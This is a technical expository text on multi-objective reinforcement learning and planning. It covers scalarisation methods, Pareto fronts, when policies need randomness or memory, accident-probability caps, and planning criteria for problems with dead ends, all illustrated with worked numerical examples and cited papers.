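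On a graph with one objective on each axis, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and higher sums give parallel lines further up and to the right. The best points are on the last of these lines to touch the set, called a supporting line. The convex hull of the set consists of all weighted averages of its points, like the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A supporting line with positive weights can touch only the upper-right edge of the hull. The point (1, 1) lies below and to the left of the segment from (3, 0) to (0, 2), so for any positive weights, at least one end of the segment has a higher weighted sum than (1, 1).

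If the taxi can toss a coin to choose between three rides in A and two in B, its average result is (1.5, 1), which dominates (1, 1). The balanced plan is then no longer Pareto-optimal, so weighted sums don't miss any Pareto-optimal plan. Grand-Clément (2026) proves in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that this also holds in general. If the agent may randomise, the achievable value vectors form a polytope, a convex shape with flat faces and finitely many corners, and each corner belongs to a deterministic stationary policy. The proof describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The possible frequencies form a polytope, and every objective is a linear function of them.

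On a polytope, the converse holds with strictly positive weights. Let v be the value vector of a Pareto-optimal policy. Among the achievable vectors x with xᵢ ≥ vᵢ for every objective, look for the one with the largest sum. The only candidate is v itself, since any other would dominate it. This search is a linear programme, so duality provides a price λᵢ ≥ 0 for each constraint xᵢ ≥ vᵢ, such that v also maximises

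Σ (1 + λᵢ)xᵢ

over all achievable vectors, without the constraints. Each weight 1 + λᵢ is at least 1. For the taxi's coin toss, weights in the ratio 2 to 3 work: three rides in A and two in B both score 6, as does every lottery between them, while the balanced plan scores 5.

Recent papers seem to disagree about whether weighted sums can reach the whole front, but their statements are all correct because they consider different kinds of policy. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* states that weighted sums can reach any point on its front, which covers stationary randomised policies. *Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) states that weighted sums can miss part of the front, but it studies deterministic policies, which people often prefer for safety or accountability. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective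 Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) explicitly states that weighted sums recover the full front when it is convex.

Convexity alone does not guarantee that strictly positive weights can select every Pareto-optimal point; the flat faces of the set of achievable values matter too. Suppose this set is a quarter of a disc, with the front running along the arc from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The point (1, 0) is Pareto-optimal, but a small move along the arc gains much more on the second objective than it loses on the first, so any positive weight on the second objective favours a different point. Che, Kim and colleagues show in *Characterizing Pareto Optima* (2020) that such points can be selected by maximising in rounds. In this example, the first round uses only the first objective. Later rounds choose among the remaining ties, and the last uses strictly positive weights. They prove that a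 point of a closed convex set is Pareto-optimal exactly when some finite sequence of such rounds selects it.

Grand-Clément's result also requires every objective to share the same transition probabilities. In one of his examples, the objectives are an agent's returns in two possible worlds, with the effects of its two actions reversed between them. Choosing between the actions with equal probability at every step gives returns of (0.67, 2.67). Tossing a coin once to choose between "first action, then second" and "second action, then first" gives (0.75, 3), which no stationary policy can match.

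### A weight for each date

No three-tier reward selects the middle route, even though no lottery dominates it on the goal and hazard curves. This does not contradict the converse, because the reward reduces each curve to one discounted value, which loses the middle route's advantage at step 5. At γ = 0.8, the middle route has discounted values of (0.37, −0.10) and the coin toss between the shortcut and the detour has (0.48, −0.10), so the coin toss dominates the middle route on these two objectives.

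A designer can restore that advantage by treating the value of each curve at each date as a separate objective. The simplest reward is 1 for reaching the goal by step 5 and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is then 0.8 for the shortcut, 0.9 for the middle route and 0 for the other two, so the agent takes the middle route. But this reward puts zero weight on every other date and on the hazard. If only the detour and the slow route are open, both have an expected reward of 0, and the agent may take the slow route.

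Small positive weights elsewhere prevent this. Suppose the designer gives G(5) a weight of 1, every other G(t) up to step 6 a weight of 0.05, and every H(t) a weight of −0.05. Reaching the goal at step 3 raises G(3) and all later values of G, so its payoff is the sum of the weights from step 3 on. The full set of payoffs is:

| Outcome | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 | t = 4 | t = 5 | t = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
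| Goal at step t | 1.25 | 1.20 | 1.15 | 1.10 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| Hazard at step t | −0.30 | −0.25 | −0.20 | −0.15 | −0.10 | −0.05 |

The middle route is worth 0.9 × 1.05 − 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.915. The shortcut is worth 0.90, the detour 0.05 and the slow route 0.015. The agent takes the middle route, or the detour if only the detour and the slow route are open.

The same method works for any undominated policy in a task with a fixed number of steps, provided the comparison includes randomised policies. Treating each state at each step as a separate state makes a time-dependent policy stationary. The values that policies can achieve on the two curves then form a polytope, so every undominated policy maximises a weighted sum with a strictly positive weight on success by each date and on avoiding the hazard up to each date. Every undominated policy is therefore the best choice for somebody whose utilities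 strictly respect the ranking of outcomes. With no limit on the number of steps, there are infinitely many objectives, and this proof no longer applies.

A six-step task has twelve weights but only eleven free choices, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change which policies are best. A three-tier reward has only two free choices, the discount factor and the weight of the hazard relative to the goal. Its weights on both curves shrink by the same factor at every step, so they can't give step 5 extra emphasis.

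It is possible to work out exactly which payoffs can select the middle route. Write aₜ for the payoff for reaching the goal at step t, and suppose that earlier arrivals pay more. Some payoff for the hazard makes the middle route best if and only if

0.9(a₅ − a₆) > 0.4(a₂ − a₆).

The delay from step 5 to step 6 must therefore account for more than 4/9 of the total loss in reward between steps 2 and 6. With a constant penalty per step, it accounts for only a quarter. With discounting it accounts for even less, because each further step of delay reduces the reward by less than the one before. This includes hyperbolic discounting, a common model of human impatience in which the discount rate falls with time.

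Using separate discount factors for goals and hazards does not help either. On the shortcut and the middle route, all accidents happen at step 1, so the hazard's discount factor changes nothing. The inequality for the goal holds for any goal discount factor.

A person who chooses the middle route cares about a particular date, as people commonly do when they have a train to catch. DeJarnette and colleagues found that their subjects mostly disliked uncertain payment dates, which discounting favours. They also found that this dislike is hard to add to the usual models. In a very broad class of those models, allowing even one choice that reflects it means giving up "stochastic impatience", a counterpart of ordinary impatience for risky choices.

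Time-dependent weights cannot select a route that a lottery dominates on the curves. Suppose a fifth route hits the hazard at step 1 with probability 0.1, reaches the goal at step 2 with probability 0.3, and reaches it at step 6 with probability 0.6. None of the four original routes dominates it, but the coin toss between the shortcut and the detour does, because it has the same risk and final chance of success and a 0.4 rather than 0.3 chance of arriving by step 2. The fifth route is Pareto-optimal only if the designer forbids lotteries, and even then no time-dependent weights select it.

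These limits apply to rewards that depend only on when the agent reaches a goal or a hazard. A designer who already knows that the middle route is best can reward the agent for entering it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that for any deterministic stationary policy, there is a reward that makes it optimal. But a reward for taking the middle route would keep the agent on it even if the route became more dangerous, unless the designer changed the reward.

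### Distance to an ideal point

Instead of adding the objectives up, a designer can look at how far a policy falls short on each one. Chebyshev scalarisation starts from an ideal point, which combines the best achievable value of each objective and usually belongs to no single policy. It multiplies each shortfall by a weight and scores the policy by the largest result:

maxᵢ λᵢ(Vᵢ* − Vᵢ).

Here Vᵢ* is the best achievable value of objective i and λᵢ is its weight. A lower score is better. The calculations here omit the tiny constant that Qiu and colleagues add to each shortfall.

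At γ = 0.8, the ideal point for the four routes is (0.64, 0), the shortcut's goal value with the detour's hazard value. With a weight of 0.4 on the goal and 0.6 on the hazard, the scores are:

| Route | Weighted shortfall on goal | Weighted shortfall on hazard | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0 | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| Middle route | 0.109 | 0.060 | 0.109 |
| Detour | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Slow route | 0.138 | 0.060 | 0.138 |

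The middle route wins because it has no very large shortfall. If the designer allows lotteries, the coin toss between the shortcut and the detour scores about 0.062 and beats the middle route. For γ above 0.9, the detour has better discounted values on both objectives, so the middle route cannot win even without lotteries. Although Chebyshev scalarisation can select points that weighted sums miss, it does not recover the information about dates that discounting removes.

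Chebyshev scalarisation also lets the designer choose how often the agent takes each action when weighted sums would tie. Qiu and colleagues consider two actions worth (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). Under equal weights, both actions and every random choice between them have the same weighted sum. Under any other weights, one of the two actions has the highest sum. A weighted sum therefore cannot make the agent take the second action 30% of the time, except by luck in how the algorithm breaks ties. With Chebyshev scalarisation, a weight of 0.3 on the first objective and 0.7 on the second makes exactly this mixture the best.

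Chebyshev scores depend only on the largest weighted shortfall, so a dominated policy can tie with one that dominates it. Qiu and colleagues prove that the policies that score best under some set of positive weights are exactly the weakly Pareto-optimal ones, and that a policy that scores best with no ties is Pareto-optimal. Röpke and colleagues give the example of the vectors (1, 2) and (1, 1), which can receive the same score if the first objective has the larger shortfall. They use an "augmented" score that breaks such ties in favour of the dominating vector.

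Maximising the worst objective, without any weights, also never selects some Pareto-optimal policies. Grand-Clément proves that at least one of the policies it does select is Pareto-optimal, provided the set of achievable values is closed and bounded, but others may not be.

### Before or after averaging

These calculations apply the Chebyshev function to a policy's expected values. Applying a non-linear function to each run before averaging can reverse the decision, as in the choice between two treatment plans.

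Suppose the city that runs the robot taxi wants to treat both neighbourhoods fairly and measures success by the square root of the product of the two numbers of rides, a measure known as Nash social welfare:

| Plan | Average rides | Welfare of the average | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ride in each neighbourhood | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Coin toss between three rides in A and two in B | (1.5, 1) | 1.22 | 0 |

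If the taxi repeats its shift every day, the coin toss gives both neighbourhoods good service over a month, but on any single day one of them gets no rides. Hayes and colleagues make the same distinction for a commuter, who may want to balance cost and comfort over many journeys or within each one.

The scalarised expected return (SER) is the welfare of the average return, and the expected scalarised return (ESR) is the average welfare. For concave welfare functions, such as Nash welfare, Jensen's inequality implies that a policy's ESR is never higher than its SER. Peng and colleagues note that a policy can still have the best possible SER and an ESR of zero, so one is not a safe substitute for the other. Their algorithm approximates the best ESR and has to keep track of the rewards that the agent has already collected.

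For the four routes, anyone who judges runs one at a time can use a weighted sum, since expected utility is always a weighted sum of the two curves. Other functions are needed when the preference concerns the policy as a whole. For example, an operator of a thousand robots might want as many as possible to arrive by step 2, with accidents limited to 10%. The best lottery is then the coin toss between the shortcut and the detour, which gets 40% of the robots there by step 2. This preference belongs with SER because the 10% limit applies to the accident rate across runs.

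Skalse and Abate study whether a single reward can reproduce preferences of this kind. They consider rankings of policies based on their values under several rewards, and ask when one reward, which depends only on the current state and action, gives the same ranking. Their answer is that it does so only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum. Apart from trivial cases, this rules out:

- maximising one objective and using the next only to break ties
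- maximising the worst objective
- counting how many objectives reach a set threshold
- maximising one objective once another has reached a threshold

The operator's 10% limit is an example of the last rule. The theorem requires the reward to rank all policies correctly, not just make the right one optimal. Skalse and Abate justify this by noting that agents in complex environments rarely find the best policy, so the reward must also rank the imperfect policies they find.

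### Finding the whole front

A designer who doesn't know the right weights can compute the whole front and choose from it. Trying many weights repeats work, since many of them lead to the same policy, and it may still miss parts of the front. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, show how to avoid this for discounted tasks with randomised policies. They prove that if every state has a positive probability of being the starting state, neighbouring corners of the front almost always belong to deterministic policies that differ in only one state.

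Their algorithm solves one weighted problem to find a first corner. It then evaluates every policy that changes the action in one state, discards the dominated ones, and builds the convex hull of the rest and the current corner. The faces of the hull that touch the corner and pass a test for Pareto optimality belong to the front. The algorithm moves to the other corners of these faces and repeats the process, with one round per corner, until it finds no new corners.

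The four routes start at the same point and differ only in the action taken there. At γ = 0.8 with equal weights, the algorithm's first corner is the shortcut. Its neighbours are the other three routes, and the algorithm discards the slow route because the middle route dominates it. The edge from the shortcut to the middle route is not part of the front, because it lies on the lower-left side of the hull. The exact front is therefore the edge from the shortcut to the detour, and the middle route is not on it.

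The Pareto front is larger if the objectives are the two curves instead. The payoffs could be 1.25 for reaching the goal at step 2, 1.11 at step 5, 1 at step 6, and 0 for hitting the hazard at step 1. The shortcut, the middle route and the detour then each have an expected payoff of 1, and the slow route has 0.9. Filling in payoffs for the other steps in the right order makes all the weights positive, so every lottery over the three tied routes is undominated.

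Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, obtain a similar result for tasks that never end and have a long-run average cost. An agent can reach any point on an edge between two corners by randomising in a single state, and the paper gives a formula for the probability. In one application, a sensor decides when to use energy to send an update. Each corner in this application is a simple threshold rule, so they find the exact front without solving any decision process.

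They also prove that if a non-linear score of the average costs always improves when a cost falls, the best policy under that score is a mixture of at most K deterministic policies, where K is the number of objectives. The taxi's coin toss has this form, with two objectives and two plans. Their assumptions exclude the four routes, because they rule out problems with two separate places where an agent can get stuck, such as a goal and a hazard. But the final step of the proof uses only geometry and also works for the polytope of discounted values.

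None of these methods finds the middle route on discounted values, because all of them allow randomisation. For deterministic policies, Röpke and colleagues propose Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation (IPRO), which checks whether any policy is strictly better than a chosen point on every objective. If one exists, IPRO adds a weakly Pareto-optimal such policy to its list. If none exists, it rules out the region above the point.

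For the four routes at γ = 0.8, maximising each objective separately finds the shortcut, with values (0.64, −0.20), and the detour, with (0.33, 0). IPRO then takes the lower of the two values on each objective and searches for a policy better than (0.33, −0.20) on both. The shortcut only ties on the hazard and the detour only ties on the goal, so only the middle route qualifies. Two more searches confirm that there are no other undominated policies.

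Röpke and colleagues prove that IPRO converges to the front, but the number of questions it may need grows exponentially with the number of objectives. If the range of each objective is ten times the permitted error, their bound is 19 questions for two objectives. Taking the goal and hazard curves at six dates each gives twelve objectives and raises the bound to about 718 billion questions.

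## Must the agent randomise or remember the past?

With a single discounted reward, an agent needs neither randomness nor memory. The future rewards it can expect from a state don't depend on how it got there, so the same action is best on every visit. Randomising doesn't help because, as Grand-Clément shows, the expected return of a random choice is the average of the returns of the actions it mixes, which is never more than the best of them. With several objectives, the argument still holds for any fixed set of weights. But an operator may want a result between those of two deterministic policies, and the agent then has to mix the two, either by choosing at random or by alternating.

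Suppose a machine can make three units of product X, three of product Y, or one of each at every step. It has only one state, so it has just three deterministic stationary policies. At γ = 0.9, these and two other policies have the following discounted output:

| Policy | Product X | Product Y |
|---|---|---|
| Always X | 30 | 0 |
| Always Y | 0 | 30 |
| Always one of each | 10 | 10 |
| Alternate, starting with X | 15.8 | 14.2 |
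| Toss a coin at every step | 15 | 15 |

None of the three deterministic stationary policies dominates another, but alternating dominates "always one of each", as it does for any γ above 0.5. The machine can alternate without randomising, but it must remember what it made last. *A Micro-Objective Perspective of Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Czarnecki, 2019) credits D. J. White's *Multi-objective infinite-horizon discounted Markov decision processes* (1982) with discovering this advantage.

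Tossing a coin also dominates "always one of each", so here randomness and memory can replace each other. Memory cannot always replace randomness. *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Objectives* (Chatterjee, Majumdar and Henzinger, 2006) describes an agent that chooses once between two states, each of which rewards only one of two objectives forever. The agent has nothing to remember when it chooses, so only a random choice gives both objectives some expected reward. The four routes are similar, since the agent chooses a route only once.

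### Replacing memory with the right odds

Chatterjee and colleagues prove that stationary randomised policies suffice when all the objectives share one discount factor. For any policy, however much it remembers, they construct a stationary policy with the same value on every objective. Like Grand-Clément's proof for weighted sums, theirs uses discounted counts of each action in each state. In state s, the stationary policy takes action a with probability

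(discounted number of times the agent takes a in s) / (discounted number of visits to s).

When the machine alternates, its discounted count is 5.26 for product X and 4.74 for product Y. A stationary policy that makes X with probability 0.526 and Y with probability 0.474 has the same discounted output, 15.8 and 14.2. This works in general because the new policy has the same discounted counts as the old one, and these counts determine the value of every objective.

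The two policies can behave differently at any given step. The alternating machine always makes X at the first step, while its stationary replacement does so 52.6% of the time. A replacement that has to match the original at every step must keep track of time as well as randomise.

### A cap on the chance of an accident

Without discounting, stationary policies can fail badly. In *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach–Avoid Problems*, Omidi, Begum and colleagues (2026) maximise the probability of reaching a goal while keeping the probability of hitting a hazard below a cap. In their example, an agent at the start can wait or try for the goal. Each try leaves it where it is with probability 0.9. Otherwise the run ends, in the hazard with probability β and in the goal with probability 1 − β.

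Take β = 0.1, so that each try reaches the goal with probability 0.09 and the hazard with probability 0.01, and set the cap at 0.09. A stationary policy has only one thing to decide, the probability of trying at each step:

| Probability of trying | Mean number of steps until the run ends | Ever reaches the goal | Ever hits the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
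| 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0 | The run never ends | 0 | 0 |

If an agent has any positive probability of trying at each step, it keeps trying until the run ends, and one in ten of these runs ends in the hazard. Lowering the probability of trying delays the outcome but doesn't change this rate. The rate exceeds the cap, so the only stationary policy allowed is never to try, which never succeeds.

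A lottery at the start solves the problem. With probability 0.9 the agent tries until the run ends, and with probability 0.1 it waits forever. It hits the hazard with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, exactly the cap, and reaches the goal with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Omidi and colleagues show that the gap in the probability of reaching the goal between the lottery and the best permitted stationary policy can be arbitrarily close to 1. For example, with β = 0.01 and a cap of 0.0099, the lottery reaches the goal 98% of the time, while the stationary policy never reaches it.

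This doesn't contradict the theorem of Chatterjee and colleagues, because their stationary policy matches only discounted values. At γ = 0.9, an agent that tries with probability 0.83 at each step has the same discounted chances of the goal and the hazard as the lottery. At γ = 0.99 the matching probability is 0.45, and at γ = 0.999 it is 0.08. All these agents eventually have a higher chance of an accident than the lottery, 10%, but enough of their accidents happen late that the discounted chances are equal. *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-run Average Objectives* (2011) draws the same contrast for long-run averages, for which memoryless policies do not suffice either.

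No policy in this example dominates the stationary policies at every date, because each try is nine times as likely to reach the goal as the hazard. This means G(t) = 9H(t) under every policy, so a policy that is ahead on one curve is behind on the other. The drawback of stationary policies is that they offer no compromise between an eventual risk of 10% and no risk.

### Giving up for good

For larger problems, Omidi and colleagues find the best policy with a linear programme, which maximises a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. It has two sets of unknowns. For each state and action, z is the long-run share of time the agent spends taking that action there, and y describes how the agent moves through the states before it settles down. The programme maximises the share of time at the goal, subject to three conditions:

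- In the long run, the flow into each state equals the flow out of it.
- For each state, z plus the net outflow of y equals the probability of starting there.
- The long-run share of time in the hazard is no higher than the cap.

An agent that reaches the goal or the hazard stays there, so its long-run share of time in either equals its probability of reaching it. In the example, the solution has z = 0.81 at the goal, 0.09 at the hazard and 0.1 for waiting at the start. It has y = 9 for trying, which is the expected number of tries. Each try ends the run with probability 0.1, so the run ends with probability 9 × 0.1 = 0.9.

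The agent then uses two stationary policies and one bit of memory. It begins with a policy that chooses actions in proportion to y and later switches permanently to one that chooses them in proportion to z. Before each action in state s, it switches with probability z/(z + y), where z and y are the totals for that state. At the starting point, this probability is 0.1/9.1, or 1 in 91, so the agent keeps trying but has a 1-in-91 chance of giving up permanently before each try. It reaches the goal with probability 0.81 and hits the hazard with probability 0.09, the same as with a single draw at the start. Omidi and colleagues call this a lottery policy too, although the agent may draw many times before it switches.

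An agent that decides again at each visit, with the same 1-in-91 chance of waiting, hits the hazard with probability 0.1. It forgets that it decided to wait and tries again at the next step, whereas the bit of memory would make the decision permanent.

The environment could achieve the same effect with a permanent exit to a safe place from which the agent never returned. A stationary policy that left with probability 1/91 at each visit, and otherwise tried, would meet the cap and succeed with probability 0.81. This agrees with a theorem in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) that stationary randomised policies suffice, even without discounting, if every objective is to reach some set of absorbing states. Without the exit, the theorem doesn't cover the objective of staying safe, because an agent can also stay safe by waiting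 forever in a state that it could leave.

Etessami and colleagues also give a task that needs both randomness and memory. The agent must have some chance of visiting one place infinitely often and some chance of visiting another infinitely often, but it can't return to the first place once it moves to the second. If it has the same nonzero chance of moving at every visit to the first place, it will eventually move, so it can't visit the first place infinitely often. It therefore has to make one random choice between the two places and remember it.

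A clock can replace the memory of the draw. For any policy, there is one that depends only on the current state and date and has the same probability of each state and action at every step. Omidi and colleagues use this result, which Derman and Strauch published in 1966, to turn their policy into a time-dependent one. To match the lottery at the start, the agent would try with a probability that falls as time passes:

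| Step | 1 | 11 | 21 | 51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of trying, if still at the start | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.04 |

The probability falls because the longer an agent has stayed at the start, the more likely it is that the lottery would have assigned it to wait. Both policies have the same G(t) and H(t) at every step. When policies are compared by these curves, a clock and a source of randomness are therefore always enough, and the agent never needs to remember its full history.

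With unlimited memory, an agent can do equally well by picking a complete plan at random at the start or by randomising as it goes. *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* (2025) attributes this to Kuhn's theorem and adds that, with finite memory, randomising along the way can achieve more. A machine that tosses a coin at every step can produce infinitely many different sequences, while a single random choice from a finite list of deterministic programs can produce only finitely many. With no memory, randomising at each visit can do worse than choosing at random at the start, as the agent with the cap shows.

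### A ship in a windy river

Omidi and colleagues test their method on a version of Zermelo's navigation problem. A ship has to reach a port without hitting the riverbanks or an island, while a random wind pushes it backwards and towards one bank. In one area of shallow water, it can anchor and stay forever. The researchers divide the river into a grid and estimate the wind's effect on each move from 100 random samples. They then compare the switching policy with a stationary policy built from the same solution, at twelve different caps on the probability of an accident. Six of these are:

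| Cap | Switching policy reaches port | Stationary policy reaches port | Stationary policy has an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35.0% | 66.9% | 66.9% | 33.1% |
| 33.1% | 66.9% | 62.0% | 28.8% |
| 23.9% | 55.5% | 51.2% | 21.0% |
| 12.5% | 34.0% | 34.0% | 12.5% |
| 6.8% | 16.0% | 13.8% | 6.3% |
| 5.0% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 5.0% |

The switching policy is better at nine of the twelve caps, by at most 4.9 percentage points. The largest relative gain is 16%, at the cap of 6.8%. Where the two differ, the stationary policy is safer than the cap requires and reaches the port less often. When the cap is so loose that it doesn't affect the best policy, a stationary policy is enough.

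These gains are far smaller than the gap in the three-state example. They may also overstate the disadvantage of stationary policies, because Omidi and colleagues compare their method with only one stationary policy at each cap, and another might do better. Their theorem covers every stationary policy in the three-state example.

The ship also gives up and anchors forever more often under a tighter cap, in 86.7% of runs at 5% compared with 44.9% at 15%. The programme counts only final outcomes, not how early the ship arrives. If the detour were closed and the cap on accidents were 10%, the middle and slow routes would tie with a success probability of 0.9. The programme could then return the slow route, even though the middle route dominates it.

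### When the exchange rate drifts

The theorem of Chatterjee and colleagues also requires the objectives to share a discount factor. A person may want the goal soon but regard an accident next year as nearly as bad as one today. Suppose the goal is worth 1 and loses 10% of its value with each step of delay, while an accident costs 0.3 and its cost falls by only 1% per step. After n steps, the weight of an accident relative to the goal has grown by a factor of

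(0.99/0.9)ⁿ = 1.1ⁿ.

Suppose the agent must first make another journey and reaches the four routes n steps after the task began. Judged from the beginning of the task, the shortcut is better than the detour as long as 0.3 × 1.1ⁿ is below about 0.648, which holds up to n = 8. The agent should therefore take the shortcut if it arrives within eight steps and the detour if it arrives later, even though it is in the same place with the same routes ahead. With a shared discount factor, the ratio would stay at 0.3 and the arrival time would not matter.

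*Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* analyses sums of rewards with different discount factors. In some of these problems, even with finitely many states and actions, no stationary policy comes close to the optimum, whether or not it randomises. But there is always an optimal policy that depends only on the state and the time step, and from some step on it depends only on the state. In the example, this is step 9, after which the agent always takes the detour. In general, the objective with the slowest discounting eventually outweighs the others.

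The drift also makes the agent's plans depend on when it starts counting. An agent that arrived at step 9 and restarted its clock would again give an accident a weight of 0.3 and take the shortcut, contrary to the original plan. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) proves from a set of axioms that no reward based only on the current state and action can combine such objectives consistently. It proposes a reward that also depends on the past and needs one extra parameter per objective.

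Different discount factors, however, do not lead to dominated policies. If the goal has a positive reward, the hazard a negative one and every other state zero, better outcomes still have strictly higher payoffs, so every optimal policy is undominated at every date.

### What a lottery means for one run

A lottery can keep the average risk within the cap while the risk in an individual run exceeds it. With a cap of 0.09, nine agents in ten are told to try, and each of these has a 10% chance of an accident, which is above the cap. The coin toss between the shortcut and the detour has an average risk of 10%, but half the agents face 20%, and their passengers could reasonably complain that the operator had promised 10%.

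The cap has to specify whether it applies before or after the agent's random draw, because the operator can see the result of the draw before the journey begins and could still cancel the journey. The operator can't do this when the wind decides the outcome. One reason to apply the cap before the draw is that the average may be what matters to the operator of a thousand robots. One might also reply to the passenger that all passengers have the same chance of an accident before the draw, and that it makes no difference to them whether the agent's random numbers or the wind decide the outcome.

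Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Categorical Deep Q-Networks*, argue for judging each run separately when a policy will run only once, as with a rescue rover. Someone who judges runs by expected utility never needs to choose between policies by lottery, because the lottery is worth only the average of those policies. If success is worth 1, an accident is worth −P and waiting forever is worth 0, the agent should always try when P is below 9 and never when P is above 9. A lottery is strictly better only for someone who has to limit the accident rate.

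Memory sometimes makes the lottery unnecessary. The agent with a cap of 0.09 could count its tries and stop after 21. It would then succeed with probability 0.802 and have an accident with probability 0.089, close to the lottery's 0.81 and 0.09. Every run would follow the same rule, and no agent would start with a risk above the cap. This works because the agent can make many small attempts. Counting would not help an agent that makes only a single choice between the shortcut and the detour.

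Another objection is that stationary deterministic policies are easier to predict and inspect. Grand-Clément points out that policies that depend on the past may have to store everything that has happened, and that randomised ones may be hard to explain to doctors. These are good reasons to avoid unnecessary complexity, but the policies here need very little memory. The switching policy stores one bit, and the rule about 21 tries stores only a counter. An inspector could treat the bit or the counter as part of the state, which would make the rule about 21 tries stationary and deterministic. Omidi and colleagues make the same point about an earlier method, whose policies are stationary only once the state includes a record of past visits to the hazard.

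Insisting on a simple policy can make planning harder. Chatterjee and colleagues show that, for discounted objectives, a computer can quickly determine whether any policy achieves a given set of values. If the policy must be stationary and deterministic, the question is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case. Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues prove in *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs* that this kind of search is NP-complete even with two objectives.

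## How do planners choose when success cannot be guaranteed?

*A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) calls computing every undominated policy impractical because it takes so much work. Planning researchers have instead developed criteria that each select a single policy. The criteria differ mainly in how they treat runs that fail.

Their common starting point is the stochastic shortest path problem (SSP), a Markov decision process with goal states and a positive cost for every action outside them. The agent stops paying when it reaches a goal, and the planner looks for the policy with the lowest expected total cost. If J(s) is the lowest expected cost from state s, then J is zero at the goal, and everywhere else

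J(s) = minₐ [C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) J(s′)].

Here C(s, a) is the cost of action a in state s, T(s, a, s′) is the probability that it leads to state s′, and the sum runs over all next states. The standard theory assumes that at least one policy is certain to reach the goal from every state, and that any policy without this certainty has infinite expected cost.

With a cost of 1 per step, the detour costs 6. The shortcut costs 2 when it succeeds, but an agent that enters the hazard never reaches the goal and keeps adding 1 per step. The shortcut's mean total cost after n steps is therefore 1.6 + 0.2n, which grows without limit. The planner takes the detour because it is the only route with a finite expected cost. If we close the detour, every remaining route has an infinite expected cost, so the planner has no basis for choosing among them.

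However, some infinite costs grow faster than others. With the detour closed, the mean total after 1,000 steps is 201.6 on the shortcut, 104.5 on the middle route and 105.4 on the slow route. In the long run, the total grows at a rate equal to the probability of failure, so the safest routes have the lowest totals. Routes with the same risk differ only in how long their successful runs take. Several criteria rank policies in this order, first by risk and then by the length of successful runs.

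### Success probability first

The simplest criterion, MAXPROB, ignores costs and maximises the probability of ever reaching the goal. It selects the detour. If the detour is closed, it may return the dominated slow route, as Omidi and colleagues' reach-avoid programme could.

Ignoring costs can also lead a planner to choose a policy that never reaches the goal. An agent that waits at the starting point for one step can still set off afterwards, so waiting doesn't reduce its chance of success. Because this is true at every step, the planner may have the agent wait forever. *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems* (Teichteil-Königsbuch, 2012) gives an example in which the standard calculation assigns a success probability of 0.95 to an action that leaves the agent where it is, although the policy of always taking that action has a success probability of zero. The algorithm that Kolobov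 and colleagues use for MAXPROB finds and removes such loops.

Adding cost as a tie-breaker deals with both problems. Kolobov and colleagues call their version iSSPUDE, for an SSP with unavoidable dead ends and an infinite penalty. Teichteil-Königsbuch calls the corresponding problem S3P, for "stochastic safest and shortest path". Let P be a policy's probability of success and E[C | success] its mean cost over successful runs. One policy is better than another if

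- its P is higher, or
- its P is the same and its E[C | success] is lower.

Kolobov and colleagues give the example of an expedition up Mount Everest, where climbers would not accept any added risk of death to save effort, but would still rather not waste it. Of the four routes, this criterion selects the detour. If the detour is closed, it selects the middle route, whose successful runs take 5 steps instead of 6.

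To find such a policy, Kolobov and colleagues first compute P\*(s), the highest probability of success from each state. They then discard every action that would lower it and replace the transition probabilities of the rest with

T(s, a, s′) P\*(s′) / P\*(s).

The new transition probability is the probability of moving to s′ given that the run eventually succeeds. With the detour closed, P\* is 0.9 at the starting point. An agent on the middle route survives the first step with probability 0.9 and is then certain to succeed, so its new probability of surviving that step is 0.9 × 1/0.9 = 1. The new problem has no dead ends, so ordinary SSP methods can solve it.

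Excluding failed runs from the cost can greatly affect which policy a planner chooses. In another example from Teichteil-Königsbuch, two policies succeed with probability 0.95 and have expected costs of 1.1 and 2.1 over all runs. A third succeeds with probability 0.05 but has an expected cost of −0.9, because its first action earns a small reward and its dead end adds no cost. A planner that minimises expected cost over all runs chooses the third policy.

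Discounting keeps the costs of failed runs finite, but they still influence the choice. Teichteil-Königsbuch tested this on a grid with two routes to the goal, both through doors that could close permanently. The safer route led to dead ends where every further move cost more. Planners that minimised discounted cost did not find the policy with the highest success probability. In a second version, the two routes were equally safe, and these planners chose the one where successful runs cost more, because failed runs cost less there.

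Among the policies with the highest success probability, Min-Cost given Max-Prob (MCMP) selects the one with the lowest expected cost over all runs, including failed ones, whose cost is counted only up to the dead end. *Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends* (Trevizan, Teichteil-Königsbuch and Thiébaux, 2017) describes this as perhaps a more natural criterion, and its algorithms ran up to ten times as fast as earlier methods. MCMP also selects the detour. With the detour closed, it selects the middle route, which has an expected cost of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6, over the slow route, which has an expected cost of 5.5.

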